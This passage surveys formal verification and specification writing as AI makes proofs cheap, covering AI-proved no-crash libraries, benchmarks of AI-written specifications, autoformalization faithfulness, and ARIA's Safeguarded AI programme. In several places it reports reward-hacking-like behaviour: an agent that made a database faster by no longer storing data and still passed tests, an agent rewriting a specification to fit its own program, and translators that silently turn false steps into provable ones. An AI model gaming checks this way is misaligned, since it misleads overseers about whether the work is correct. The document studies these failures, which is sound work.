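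Claude could not prove some of the targets. Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those, along with the proofs for targets whose code needed no changes. The unproved targets had specifications but no proofs, which is the opposite of the bottleneck Rozier describes and good evidence that proof is still the harder part for generic properties.

### What "does not crash" leaves out

The specification was easy to write because nobody had to know what the libraries were for. The same one-sentence specification applies to an XML parser and an image reader, and a parser that ignored its input and exited immediately would also satisfy it.

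A generic theorem can also cover requirements specific to the program if a programmer has written them into the code as assertions. For example, if flight-plan software contains an assertion that the exit from the UK must come after the entry, and stops with an error when it doesn't, then "the program never stops with an error" implies that the exit always comes after the entry. But the theorem covers only the program-specific requirements that somebody thought of and wrote down.

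Security researchers call a fault in a program's own rules a logic bug. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), published six weeks after the proofs, explains that these bugs break implicit rules about how the software should work and rarely cause failures that automated tools detect. A crash is an oracle, or a sign that something is wrong, for any program. If a banking program lets one customer read another's statements, nothing crashes, and a tool can't detect the fault unless it has the rules for who may see what. The researchers tried four ways of finding logic bugs with language models, and the simplest worked best.

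### lean-zip and the compressor that does nothing

A property tied to a program's purpose can be just as short. lean-zip is a data-compression program in Lean, from a project led by Kim Morrison. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, describes its main theorem, which is that compressing data and then decompressing it gives back exactly the original. In symbols, for all data x and every compression setting s,

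decompress(compress(x, s)) = x

This guarantee is valuable because a compressor that damages one file in a billion is dangerous. But the theorem doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller, so a program that returns its input unchanged when compressing and decompressing also satisfies it.

No program can meet the first requirement if we add the obvious fix, which is to require that the output always be shorter than the input. There are four strings of two bits (00, 01, 10 and 11) but only three shorter strings (0, 1 and the empty string), so two of the four would have to share an output, and the decompressor could not restore both. The same problem arises at every length, because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones.

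Requiring the output to follow a standard format doesn't help much either. DEFLATE, the usual format inside zip files, lets a program store data uncompressed with a short label in front. An author could require that the program shrink a particular collection of English text by at least half. That rules out a program that never compresses anything, but someone then has to choose the collection based on what people want to compress.

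In practice no programmer would deliver a compressor that compresses nothing, but an AI agent told to improve one number might. Lorica describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the result passed its tests. The same article suggests, after a conversation with Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura, that proofs could speed up AI coding, because an agent could try any change as long as Lean still accepted the theorem. But if lean-zip's theorem were the only constraint, copying the data unchanged would be hard to beat for speed. An agent that searches harder for a faster program is more likely to find one that omits something the specification should have required.

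A proof that a program serves its purpose also doesn't guarantee the generic property. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes fuzzing a verified program for zlib, another common compression format. The fuzzing found a buffer overflow, the kind of memory fault that Claude found in libexpat. The bug was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs, which the proof had assumed was correct. A proof about the complete compiled program would have had to cover the runtime too.

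### Taking the specification from a standard or from the code

Claude went beyond generic properties in some cases. According to OpenNET, it proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code conforms to RFC 1950, the published description of the zlib format. When a format has a precise public standard that people accept, as PDF did not, most of the specification is already written.

Somebody still has to translate the standard into formal language. ML-KEM is a method for two computers to agree on a secret key, defined by the American government standard FIPS 203. The company Cryspen publishes a library with a formal specification of ML-KEM. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) argues that part of this specification has computed a different function from the one in the standard since its first version in August 2024. Checking the proof that the code matched the specification would probably have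 exposed the difference, but the developers had told the tool to accept that proof without checking it, while a status page listed the component as verified. Symbolic Software is one side in a dispute, and Cryspen has published a response. If the charge is right, a wrong specification lasted in a field that Dodds ranks as the easiest to specify, even though anyone could compare it with a public document.

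Many programs have no such document. Python's manual covers normal use but has little on odd cases, such as an object that changes a table while Python is searching the table for it. In practice, the behavior of CPython, the main program for running Python, defines the language. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, therefore had AI agents copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line. Before trying to prove anything about a copy, the agents ran it and the original on tens of thousands of inputs to check that they agreed. An agent that had not written the copy had to accept the work.

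The agents had finished 4,071 functions by November 2026, about 16 percent of the total, in 613,318 lines of Lean. They also produced 418 bug reports. The copies reproduce CPython's mistakes, just as the Irvine team had to reproduce those in the TCAS II pseudocode. But to prove a theorem about a function, an agent has to state what the function does in every case, including the odd ones. If the stated behavior looks absurd, someone can report it as a bug.

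About 55 of the 418 reports describe ways for ordinary Python code to crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. An attempt to prove that the code never crashes would have run into those 55. Most of the other bugs are minor, so if these reports are typical, proving a generic property like this would catch only about one bug in eight, but those would include many of the worst.

### The dispute over what cheap proofs establish

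In September 2026, before the Anthropic and Theorem announcement, Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, posted that a model had needed only a couple of short prompts to formalise part of Anthropic's own software. The work led to 16 sets of fixes. Some readers concluded that anyone could now verify software with a prompt, while others concluded that nobody knew what such proofs were about.

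Tolmach and Klaus, engineers at Runtime Verification, a company that verifies software for clients, take a position between these. *The proof is in the spec* (2026) accepts that the bugs were real and calls the method an excellent way to find more, but denies that it shows the code is correct. As proofs become cheaper, they write, "the bottleneck has moved to specification, modeling," and the choice of assumptions. Their firm makes some of its money from that kind of expertise, but this does not affect whether the argument is sound.

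Their example is a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Someone first has to decide whether to prove that the queue never corrupts memory, that items leave in the order they arrived, or that one stalled part can't block the others. Someone also has to decide what should happen if memory runs out. The proof checker doesn't settle either question. The queue at NATS that kept returning the French Bee plan could have been proved never to lose a message.

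Tolmach and Klaus also worry about the model. If an AI translates a program into Lean, the proofs are about the translation, and they can succeed even if it leaves out an error case. Tolmach and Klaus would rather use a translator that follows fixed rules, because an engineer who finds a mistake in a rule can correct every translation that used it. An easier check is to run the program and its Lean model on the same inputs, as Andrews and Zhang did.

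Neither worry is a strong objection to the 239 theorems. They are about the compiled programs themselves, so nobody had to rewrite the libraries in Lean or Rocq, and the property is too simple to misstate easily. The descriptions of RISC-V and Linux could still be wrong, and one mistake there could undermine all 239 theorems. But carefully checking two descriptions is much less work than checking 239. Anthropic has published the parts of the work that people have to trust and invited others to examine them.

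Keles is more concerned about the word "verified". When a tester finds a bug, anyone can read the report and try it out. A proof makes a claim about every input, so a mistake in any of the definitions and models it rests on can invalidate it, and few people can review those. Readers used to have some protection because proofs took so much work that nobody would spend years on a trivial property, and because other researchers reviewed the work and built on it. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by a thousand, and at that volume neither safeguard works.

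Keles therefore wants people to stop calling software "verified" and instead state which properties of which program have been proved and what the proof assumes. Keles thinks the October announcement and Google DeepMind's announcement about its verification work for the messaging app Signal both did this. The press also reported some of the caveats, which is surprising given Dodds's experience with clients. EconoTimes put "no-crash" in its headline and told readers that the libraries might have other bugs.

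The enthusiasts do not really deny any of this. *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026) introduces an interview with de Moura about a verified software stack, in which every layer that a program depends on would have a proof, and lists the growing importance of specifications among its topics. Kleppmann would prefer AI-written code to human code if the AI could prove it correct, which requires a specification. The disagreement is about how useful proofs are while specifications remain weak. They seem very useful against attacks on software, because a memory fault that lets an intruder in is dangerous whatever the program is for. There is similar hope for the computers that run AI, and Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) presents a RAND study of whether formal methods could meaningfully secure them.

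### Generic properties in an air traffic system

Flight-planning software reads messages from hundreds of airlines, and a badly formed message might make it write outside its own memory. A no-crash proof would rule that out. Years before language models could help, engineers proved that the air traffic control system iFACTS was free of such errors, but they had written it in SPARK with proof in mind. AI could bring the same assurance to old code that nobody designed for proof, at a price its owners might pay.

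The theorem would need some changes. A test program reads one input and exits, but a control centre's software should run for months, so the author would have to replace "exits normally" with something like "is always ready for the next message". The 64 MB limit on input would matter too. If a flight plan is 2 kilobytes, FPRSA-R would reach that limit after about 32,000 plans, which it would receive in 40 hours at its busiest rate. The proof would also have to deal with several programs running at once.

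A proof that the software could not crash might have prevented the failure of August 2023, depending on how the programmers had coded the shutdown. If the software stopped through a failed assertion, the attempt at a proof would have failed on flight plans like French Bee's, and someone would have found the fault. But NATS describes a program that recorded an error and deliberately put itself into maintenance mode, which does not count as a crash. The same theorem could also be true of a program that never stopped and sent controllers the wrong route.

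At Überlingen and Warsaw, and on Lion Air flight 610, the software that contributed to the accident kept running, so a proof that it could not crash would not have prevented the accidents. The NATS failure of September 2026 is less clear because an old defect had corrupted stored data. A generic proof would have exposed the defect if the program wrote past the end of a table. But if the program calculated a wrong value and stored it in the right place, exposing the defect would have required a specification of the correct value.

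## Tests of AI systems that write specifications

Claude could prove so much about the 123 libraries partly because programmers had already decided, in their fuzz tests, what counted as a failure. For most requirements, nobody has decided this. If specification is the bottleneck, an AI agent should do much better when given a correct specification than when it has to write its own. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ordinary software.

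### Writing a specification or receiving one

Ma and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real bug reports and other requests from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent reads a request and changes the code, and it succeeds if the new code passes tests that the agent hasn't seen. The researchers added a formal specification to each request, along with a corrected program and a proof that the program meets the specification.

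One request concerns a plotting library that cuts off part of a histogram. The specification requires the library to compute a box that contains every point of the plot and has at least one point on each of its four sides. Without the rule about the sides, a box a thousand times too large would meet the specification.

The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and used three verification tools in turn. Nagini checks ordinary Python with added annotations. Velvet checks programs written inside Lean and uses an SMT solver for the proofs. With Lean alone, the agent writes the proofs itself. The table gives the percentage of requests the agent resolved. The agent used no tool in the first condition, so the result of one run appears in all three columns.

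| | Nagini | Velvet | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No specification | 85.0 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| The agent writes the specification | 85.6 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| The agent receives a correct specification | 96.2 | 94.0 | 95.2 |

One percentage point is five requests, so the differences between the first two rows are too small to mean anything. But a correct specification led to between 45 and 56 more fixes.

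To find the faults in the agent's specifications, Ma and colleagues had it write them without submitting a fix, and three AI auditors tried to break each one. The share that passed was 46 percent with Nagini, 60 percent with Velvet and 61 percent with Lean. By far the most common fault was covering too little of the program. For example, if users ask for a new date format, the agent might specify exactly how the program writes dates but leave out how it reads them back. The proof would then succeed even if the program could not open its own files.

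If that is the usual fault, telling the agent where to look might help. In another condition, the only help the agent received was the names of the functions and files that the accepted fix changes. Ma and colleagues scored this condition more strictly, because the fix also needed a proof and AI judges had to agree that the proved program matched the submitted code. Averaged over the three tools, the agent scored 84.7 percent with its own specifications, 91.1 percent with its own specifications plus the names, and 94.2 percent with correct specifications. The names alone closed about two-thirds of the gap. So the agent was reasonably good at stating what a given function should do, but worse at judging how much of the program a request affected.

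Formal notation does not seem to have been the obstacle either. An AI agent also wrote the correct specifications when Ma and colleagues built the benchmark, but it could see the accepted fix and the hidden tests, so it knew what the developers wanted.

Some requests don't contain that information. In one, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn complains about a threshold and proposes limiting it to 1. The developers made it infinite instead, and the hidden test checks for infinity, which isn't mentioned in the request. Ma and colleagues let the correct specification reveal such a detail for 11 to 37 requests, depending on the tool. An agent writing its own specification would have to guess such details, however good it was at writing formulas.

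Ma and colleagues also tried supplying the specification in structured English. The agent then passed the hidden tests on 97.8 percent of requests, more than with any formal version. But only 80.0 percent of these fixes passed when an AI auditor searched for inputs on which they behaved differently from the developers' own. With formal specifications, the average fell only from 95.1 to 94.2 percent when the agent also had to supply a proof. However, the auditor looked for any difference from the accepted fix, whereas a proof covers only what is in the specification. The results still suggest that most of the benefit on the tests came from knowing what the developers wanted, and that it hardly mattered whether this was written in English or a formal language.

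Writing specifications for the benchmark is very different from writing them for an aircraft. Half of the accepted fixes add four lines or fewer, and every request already had an accepted fix that defined the right answer. The auditors were AI models, and Ma and colleagues call the models' verdicts evidence rather than proof. The domain assumptions were also unusually easy to check, because most of them described existing functions that the fix calls. Anyone could test such an assumption by running the function on many inputs, but nobody can run a hundred thousand trials with a pilot or a wet runway. The agent got the benchmark's assumptions about these functions wrong in at most 5 percent of cases.

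### Too weak and too strong

A specification can go wrong in two directions. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, illustrate both with a search through a sorted list. The program receives a list of numbers in ascending order and a number to look for. It must return the first position where the number occurs, counting from 0, or −1 if the number isn't there. Take the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30:

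| Specification of the result | 20 is at 1 (right) | 20 is at 3 (wrong) | 24 gives −1 (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any position that holds the number, or −1 if there is none | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| The first position that holds the number | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| The first position that holds the number, or −1 if there is none | accepts | rejects | accepts |

The specification in the top row is too weak, because a program that returns 3 can be proved to meet it. The one in the middle row is too strong. When the number is missing, no position would be correct, so no program can meet it.

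Conditions on the input have the opposite effect. If the specification covers only lists in which no number repeats, the program no longer has to handle the list above. A common search method starts in the middle of the list and stops at the first match it meets, so it would return position 2 for that list. A proof that this program finds the first occurrence would still succeed, because a list without repeats has only one occurrence to find. FPRSA-R's search similarly relied on waypoint codes not repeating.

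Researchers use "sound" and "complete" for these properties, but not consistently. Agarwal and colleagues call a specification sound if it accepts nothing wrong and complete if it accepts everything right. Ma and colleagues swap the two meanings.

### Four ways to measure a specification

The most direct way to test a specification is to try it on examples. Agarwal and colleagues collected 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, and asked AI agents to specify them for Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs. The examples came from Codeforces too. They included correct answers, as well as realistic wrong answers and invalid inputs from the site's "hacking" feature, in which competitors devise inputs to break each other's programs. A specification had to correctly classify every example for its problem, typically more than 200.

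Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8 percent of the problems, GPT-5.3 Codex on 57.8 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1 percent. Three models with downloadable weights scored between 21 and 26 percent. GPT-5.3 Codex would have scored 76.6 percent if Agarwal and colleagues had checked only that specifications accept correct examples. Almost a fifth of its specifications therefore accepted every correct example but also at least one incorrect one.

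The same study has some of the best evidence that specifying can be harder than programming, at least for AI. Agarwal and colleagues took 187 problems that GPT-5.3 Codex had specified wrongly and asked it to solve them in Python, and it solved 153. Part of the difference may be due to training data, which includes far more Python than Verus, although the agents had the Verus documentation and a worked example.

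Mutation produces wrong behaviour without competitors. A researcher makes a small change to a correct program, such as replacing "less than" with "greater than", and checks whether the specification rejects the result. If the specification accepts a mutant, it permits that error. Ma and colleagues required the specifications in their benchmark to reject most such mutants. But mutants are slightly altered versions of one program, so they tend to miss what that program's author never considered.

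Another way to test a specification is to prove that it is equivalent to a reference written by experts. The proof covers every input, but the test depends on the reference being right, which *VerusEval* (2026), another test of specifications for Verus, openly assumes. The proofs are also hard. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) note a success rate of 0.6 percent on an earlier benchmark that required both an equivalence proof and a verified program.

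Yang and colleagues ran an easier test. They took 164 small Python problems and asked a model to prove in Rocq that a specification accepts each correct output. Specifications by Gemini 3 Pro Preview passed on 28.0 percent of the problems. Specifications written and reviewed by specialists passed on only 30.5 percent, with the same model attempting the proofs. The specialists' score was low because the model failed to find the proofs, not because they had got two-thirds of the problems wrong. When a proof fails, either the specification or the prover may be at fault, so a low score on this kind of test is weak evidence of a bad specification.

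Many specifications failed because they were not valid Rocq, rather than because they had the wrong meaning. This was true of about a fifth of Gemini's specifications and most of those by older models. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) reports similar results for another program verifier. Models often had difficulty writing specifications that compiled and contained enough information for the verifier to use, though they rarely wrote contradictory ones.

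The easiest way to check a specification is to ask an AI model whether it matches the requirement. Agarwal and colleagues gave GPT-5.3 Codex 191 specifications that it had written itself, all valid Verus but wrong, and it approved 49 of them. For each of the 49, the examples included a definite case that the specification got wrong.

### Specifications that copy faulty code

People often want to verify existing code that may contain a bug. An AI model that reads both the requirement and the code may specify what the code does rather than what the requirement says. Haydon's agent did this when it rewrote the flight-plan specification to match its program.

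Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* They collected 1,403 C programs written by people for programming competitions, 903 of which were wrong. They gave three models each program and its requirement, without saying whether the program was right, and had them write a specification for the verifier Frama-C. If the specification is faithful, verification of a wrong program should fail.

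GPT-5.5 produced the following for the 903 wrong programs:

| Outcome | Programs |
|---|---|
| Faithful, and verification fails as it should | 235 |
| Verification fails, but the specification is wrong too | 156 |
| Verification succeeds because the specification copies the bug | 27 |
| Verification succeeds because the specification is too weak | 6 |
| The automatic classification could not decide | 303 |
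| Not valid in Frama-C's language | 176 |

The 33 cases in which verification succeeded are the dangerous ones, because an engineer would have had a proof that a faulty program was correct. They make up less than 4 percent of the total, and in most of them the model had followed the code. Far more often, the specification was useless. The other two models also wrote faithful specifications for only about a quarter of the wrong programs. All three models ran with extended reasoning switched off, so these figures probably understate what they can do.

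The results for correct programs show why copying is tempting. GPT-5.5's specifications led to a successful proof for 183 of 500 correct programs when it saw only the code, but for 126 when it also saw the requirement. In one problem, a diamond of order 1 is a single square, and each higher order adds all the squares that touch the edges of the previous diamond. The program calculates the number of squares as

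2n(n − 1) + 1

When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it put this formula into the specification, and the proof succeeded immediately. When it was also given the requirement, it defined the count step by step, as the requirement does, and Frama-C could not prove that this definition agrees with the formula. The second specification is better because it is independent of the program and could have exposed a wrong formula, but anyone who judges specifications by whether the proof succeeds would choose the first.

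HoarePrompt, a plain-language method, was better than the formal route at telling correct programs from faulty ones. It has a model reason through a program step by step in English and then decide whether the program meets the requirement. With GPT-5.5, it recognised 87.5 percent of the correct programs in a smaller sample and wrongly approved 6.4 percent of the faulty ones. The formal route, using the same model, recognised only about a quarter of the correct programs. HoarePrompt's judgements are not proofs, but they were more useful for finding bugs.

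### Silent corrections

A related fault appears in autoformalization, which researchers use to check mathematical reasoning. A model translates each step of an argument into Lean, and a prover then tries to prove the translation. The check fails if the model translates a false step into a true statement.

*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 12,784 steps from correct solutions to mathematics problems. A model altered each step to make it false, and eight translation systems were then given both versions. If a prover can prove the translation of a false step, the translation system has silently corrected the error.

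One example starts from 3ˣ = 5. The original step correctly concludes that 3ˣ⁺² = 45, because raising the exponent by 2 multiplies the result by 9. The altered step replaces 45 with 51. The translation system Kimina handled the original properly and let x be any real number, but in the altered version it made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, since 3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9, so the premise is never true and any conclusion follows from it, including 3ˣ⁺² = 51. A landing rule held vacuously in the same way when no pilot could request a landing.

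The four systems trained specifically for translation all made many silent corrections, and those that were better at translating valid steps made more. Cornish and colleagues suspect that the training is responsible, because it rewards statements that a prover can prove. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, made far fewer. The test can detect only translations that turn a false step true or a true step false, so a system that translated every true step as 0 = 0 and every false step as 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

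Students' work shows the same pattern. In *LeanSide* (2026), experts compared the steps of students' proofs with their Lean translations. They judged 2 percent of the translations unfaithful when the student's step was correct, but about 19 percent (22 of 117) when it was incorrect. In 12 cases, the student had made a mistake such as multiplying two matrices of incompatible sizes. Lean rejects even a statement that contains such a product, so the software kept revising the translation until Lean accepted it. This corrected the student's mistake, although the software had been instructed to preserve mistakes.

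A single change of word order can make a translation wrong. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the theorem that a continuous function on a suitable set reaches a maximum. The correct statement is that there is some x such that, for every y, f(y) ≤ f(x). A translation that swaps the two halves becomes "for every y there is some x such that f(y) ≤ f(x)", which is true of any function because x can be y itself. Lean accepts both statements, and a prover can prove both.

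For an engineer specifying an aircraft system, a translator that silently corrects requirements would be worse than one that makes an obvious mistake. If two written requirements conflict, the engineer needs to know. Changing one until everything is consistent hides the conflict, and the proof that follows makes the result look trustworthy.

### What newer models change

Most of these results come from models that newer ones have since surpassed. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) compares older and newer models on the same task, translating 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into Lean.

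Their older system was an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could search Lean's library and read Lean's error messages. Lean accepted 87.2 percent of its translations as valid, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7 percent as faithful. Three people reviewed all 67 translations that Lean had accepted and the judges had rejected, and a majority agreed with the judges on 54.

One of the errors would be easy to miss because the Lean statement looks like a word-for-word translation of the textbook's. The textbook states that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. But some matrices have no inverse, and Lean's library defines the inverse of such a matrix as the zero matrix. A set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets both conditions but doesn't contain the identity, so the translated statement is false.

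Lean's error messages helped the agent write more valid translations, but some of the repairs that removed the errors also changed the meaning, as with the students' matrices. With no tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 valid translations, and the judges accepted 45. When it could read the error messages, it produced 203 valid ones, and the judges accepted 127. The number of valid translations that the judges rejected rose from 9 to 76.

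Zhang and colleagues then tried GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 without any tools. Lean accepted 94.3 and 96.0 percent of their translations, respectively. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83.3 percent of each model's translations, compared with 20.7 percent of its own. The 83.3 percent figure understates the newer models' accuracy, because a closer review by two other AI systems attributed only 4 of the 54 rejections to mistakes in translation and most of the rest to errors by the judge. In one case, GPT-5.2 had given two nearly identical translations scores of 10 and 2. If its acceptances are as reliable as they were for the older agent, about nine in ten of the new translations are faithful.

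Caution is warranted because nobody reviewed the newer models' accepted translations, Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers of its own work, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. But the improvement is too large for these problems to explain, so the older failure rates are a poor guide to what current models can do with a clear text.

A textbook theorem states its conditions, and a careful reader can work out what it means without asking the author. The scikit-learn request did not contain the answer. Better translation helps with texts like the theorem, but it is much less clear that it helps when the text leaves the decision open. Ma and colleagues tested only Claude Opus 4.8, which is older than both of Zhang's newer models. Repeating their experiment with a current model would show how much of the ten-point gap remains.

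### Remedies that researchers have tested

Wang and colleagues had the model first write down, from the requirement alone, what should be true before and after the program runs. The model then received the code, wrote the full specification, and revised it with help from Frama-C's messages and an AI judge that could stop the revisions even if verification failed. Across the three models, the share of wrong programs with a faithful specification rose from 25.0 to 29.5 percent. The first step made almost no difference by itself, and for GPT-5.5 the later revisions slightly reduced the number of faithful specifications. Once a specification has correctly exposed a bug, further revision can only make it worse, and the model often failed to stop there.

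*Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 400 problems in C, Java, Rust and Python. Each model wrote a specification and then a program to meet it. On average, 71.0 percent of the programs passed verification, but only 44.1 percent did so with a specification that covered the whole requirement. More than a third of the programs that passed were therefore verified against incomplete specifications.

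To address this, they had the model list every separate constraint in the requirement, turn the list into a specification, and check the result for omissions. The specifications became more complete, but overall success rose only to 45.6 percent because fewer programs passed verification. Also letting the model repair its programs raised success to 49.1 percent.

When Kimi K2.7 Code wrote fuller specifications in Rust, the number of programs it verified fell from 91 to 60 out of 100. Qian and colleagues suggest that a more demanding specification makes the program and proof harder to write. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model verified 93 programs when it was given complete specifications that people had prepared. Its own specifications probably either were harder to work with than necessary or included conditions that the requirement did not.

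None of these remedies improved results as much as naming the right functions did in the experiment by Ma and colleagues, or as much as switching to a newer model did for Zhang and colleagues. Wang's and Qian's remedies both reorganise information the model already has, so listing a requirement's contents will not recover anything it omits.

### Asking the engineer

In the experiments by Ma, Agarwal, Wang and Qian, the AI worked from a fixed text and could not ask anyone questions. The optimistic case for AI is strongest on real projects, where there are people to ask. People at Galois and at the Dagstuhl seminar on specifications have suggested that AI could question engineers, propose counterexamples and draft alternatives for them to choose between.

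Two drafts of the same specification are useful even if both contain mistakes. A solver can often find an input on which they differ, and the engineer can then decide what should happen in that case without reading either formula. For the sorted list, the question would be whether 3 is an acceptable answer when 20 first appears at position 1. For scikit-learn, it would be whether the threshold should be 1 or infinity. A developer could answer either question in seconds, which would give the agent the information it lacked.

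AI has also shown some ability to find errors in specifications. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the AI reviewers flagged 47 of the 57 translations that people had judged unfaithful. They also found two errors that most of the human reviewers had missed. One of these was a translation that left out the condition that a is no greater than b, without which the statement is false. AI review that misses about one error in six can't replace a proof, but it is much better than no review.

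The A320's spoilers illustrate how this might work for a safety-critical system, and how it could fail. Suppose an AI drafts one rule that requires weight on both landing gear legs before the spoilers deploy, and another that requires it on only one. If the AI asked about the case where the rules disagree, an engineer would think of a banked landing like the one at Warsaw. But the engineer might reasonably answer that the spoilers should wait, since the turning wheels would soon release them anyway. To get a better answer, the AI would have to mention a wet runway, where the wheels might not turn fast enough to release the spoilers.

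If both drafts leave out the same thing, comparing how they respond to inputs will not reveal the omission. Two drafts of the requirements for MCAS might differ in many ways and still both assume that pilots respond within 3 seconds. Using two different models may not help much, because different models tend to make the same errors, as Zhang and colleagues point out. If an AI did question the 3-second assumption, someone would have to time pilots in a simulator with a shaking control column and conflicting instruments, because the engineer could not settle the question by reasoning alone.

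To test whether an AI system produces the right questions, it would be better to follow projects still in design than to use past accidents, because current models were trained on the accident reports. The test would count how many of the system's questions led engineers to change a requirement and how many only took up their time.

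## Safeguarded AI: writing a safety specification for an AI system

An AI system can also be the thing that needs a specification. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed an approach called guaranteed safe AI, meant for AI systems that act with little supervision or work where a mistake could kill people. It has three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the outside world.
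- The safety specification states, also mathematically, which of those effects are acceptable.
- The verifier supplies a proof that the AI system meets the safety specification, provided the world model is accurate.

In Zave and Jackson's terms, the world model is W. The safety specification, despite its name, is mostly R, because it describes the world rather than the software's inputs and outputs. Nobody has to write S, the kind of document that the iFACTS programmers worked from, because the AI system takes its place. The verifier has to prove that W and the system's behaviour together imply R, and people have only W and R to read and check.

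Dalrymple was also the first director of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research for the British government.

### What a specification for a power grid would contain

*How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) uses the electricity grid as its main example. Grid operators keep spare power stations running at part load, partly because they don't know exactly how close they are to a blackout. An AI controller might waste less by deciding minute by minute when to charge and discharge batteries. Experts, helped by AI, would turn requirements such as "never let voltage drop below X level" into equations. An AI would produce a controller and a proof, and a separate program would check the proof. Once the controller was in use, its operators would monitor whether the grid still matched the model.

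The voltage rule also needs an upper limit, because generators disconnect themselves when the voltage is too high. Dalrymple's article begins with the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, which investigators for Europe's grid operators later traced to excessive voltage. The specification must also define how much demand the grid has to serve. Otherwise a controller could avoid overloading any line by cutting off every customer.

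Dalrymple's other example is "always maintain Y minutes of backup power". Suppose that Y is 30 and that a town uses 20 megawatts. Its battery must then hold at least 10 megawatt-hours:

G (stored energy ≥ 10 MWh)

If the battery holds no more than 10 megawatt-hours, this rule, taken literally, forbids the town from ever using its backup. The author can restrict the rule to times when the main supply is working. But when the supply returns after a 30-minute outage, the battery is empty, and no controller can fill it at once. So the rule also needs a deadline for recharging. At 5 megawatts, the battery takes 2 hours to fill, and a second outage during that time would leave the town with less than 30 minutes of backup power. Somebody has to decide whether to accept that risk or pay for another battery.

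Few requirements for a grid can be absolute, since enough failures at once will black out any network. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised thesis for the programme from May 2026, therefore describes specifications as claims about probability, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. That baseline would be much too easy for a grid, which fails sooner or later if nobody adjusts it. A comparison with today's human operators would be a better test.

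The probabilities come from the world model. Suppose the specification allows a chance of 1 in 100,000 that both lines into a town fail on the same day, and records show that each line fails on between 1 and 3 days in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is at most 9 in a million, which is just within the limit. But one storm can bring down both lines. Without the assumption of independence, the chance could be as high as 3 in 1,000, which is 300 times the limit. Ammann wants the programme's modelling languages to handle cases like this, where people know a range but not an exact probability. The author still has to decide whether to assume independence.

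If the grid cannot supply everyone, the specification also has to determine who loses power first. Ammann treats this kind of choice as a political problem and wants the people affected to have ways to deliberate over which risks are acceptable.

### Proving a limit on the probability

Ammann's thesis relies heavily on certificates, which are mathematical objects that are hard to find but much easier to check. A certificate called a supermartingale can prove, for example, that the chance of a blackout is at most 1 in 10,000. It gives every state of the grid a score of zero or more, and the scores must meet three conditions:

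- The score is at most 0.0001 when the controller starts.
- The score is at least 1 in every state that counts as a blackout.
- From any other state, the average score one step later is no higher than the score now.

If we follow every possible future of the grid and stop each one at its first blackout, the average score starts at 0.0001 or less and never rises. Each future that ends in a blackout has a score of at least 1, so if more than 1 in 10,000 ended that way, the average would be above 0.0001. Therefore, at most 1 in 10,000 futures can end in a blackout.

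A neural network can learn the scores, and nobody has to understand how it produced them, because the checker only needs to confirm the three conditions. This makes it possible to prove properties of a controller that is also a neural network. But the averages in the third condition come from the world model, and people have to decide which states count as a blackout, including whether to count a state in which one town loses power while the national grid keeps running.

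### How ARIA's programme changed

The programme originally had three parts: modelling and specification tools, machine learning, and applications. ARIA planned to give all £18 million of the machine-learning money to one organisation, but Dalrymple cancelled the grant in late 2025. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every recent frontier model had exceeded expectations, so many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop would probably arrive anyway.

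The £18 million went to the tools. ARIA's page of funded *Safeguarded AI* projects lists 22 teams working on the theory behind them. Their joint task is to define languages for world models, specifications and certificates. Other teams are building software in which AI agents will store and check proofs, and ways for people to write and review specifications. Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

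This somewhat supports the claim that specification is becoming the bottleneck, because a funder committed money expecting AI companies to supply the proving ability but not the tools for modelling and specification. But that expectation is only a prediction, and part of the money pays for faster proof checking.

Ammann gives a second reason for revising the thesis. The original hope was for international agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's actions against a world model and a specification. That agreement now looks less likely to come in time, so the programme aims instead to make society more resilient.

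The applications changed even more. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), excluded verified software because AI researchers already considered it possible and valuable. It asked for physical systems that involved no unsolved science but were difficult because "there's just a lot of moving parts". Teams were to find out what customers needed, then draft models and specifications by hand. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports nine teams.

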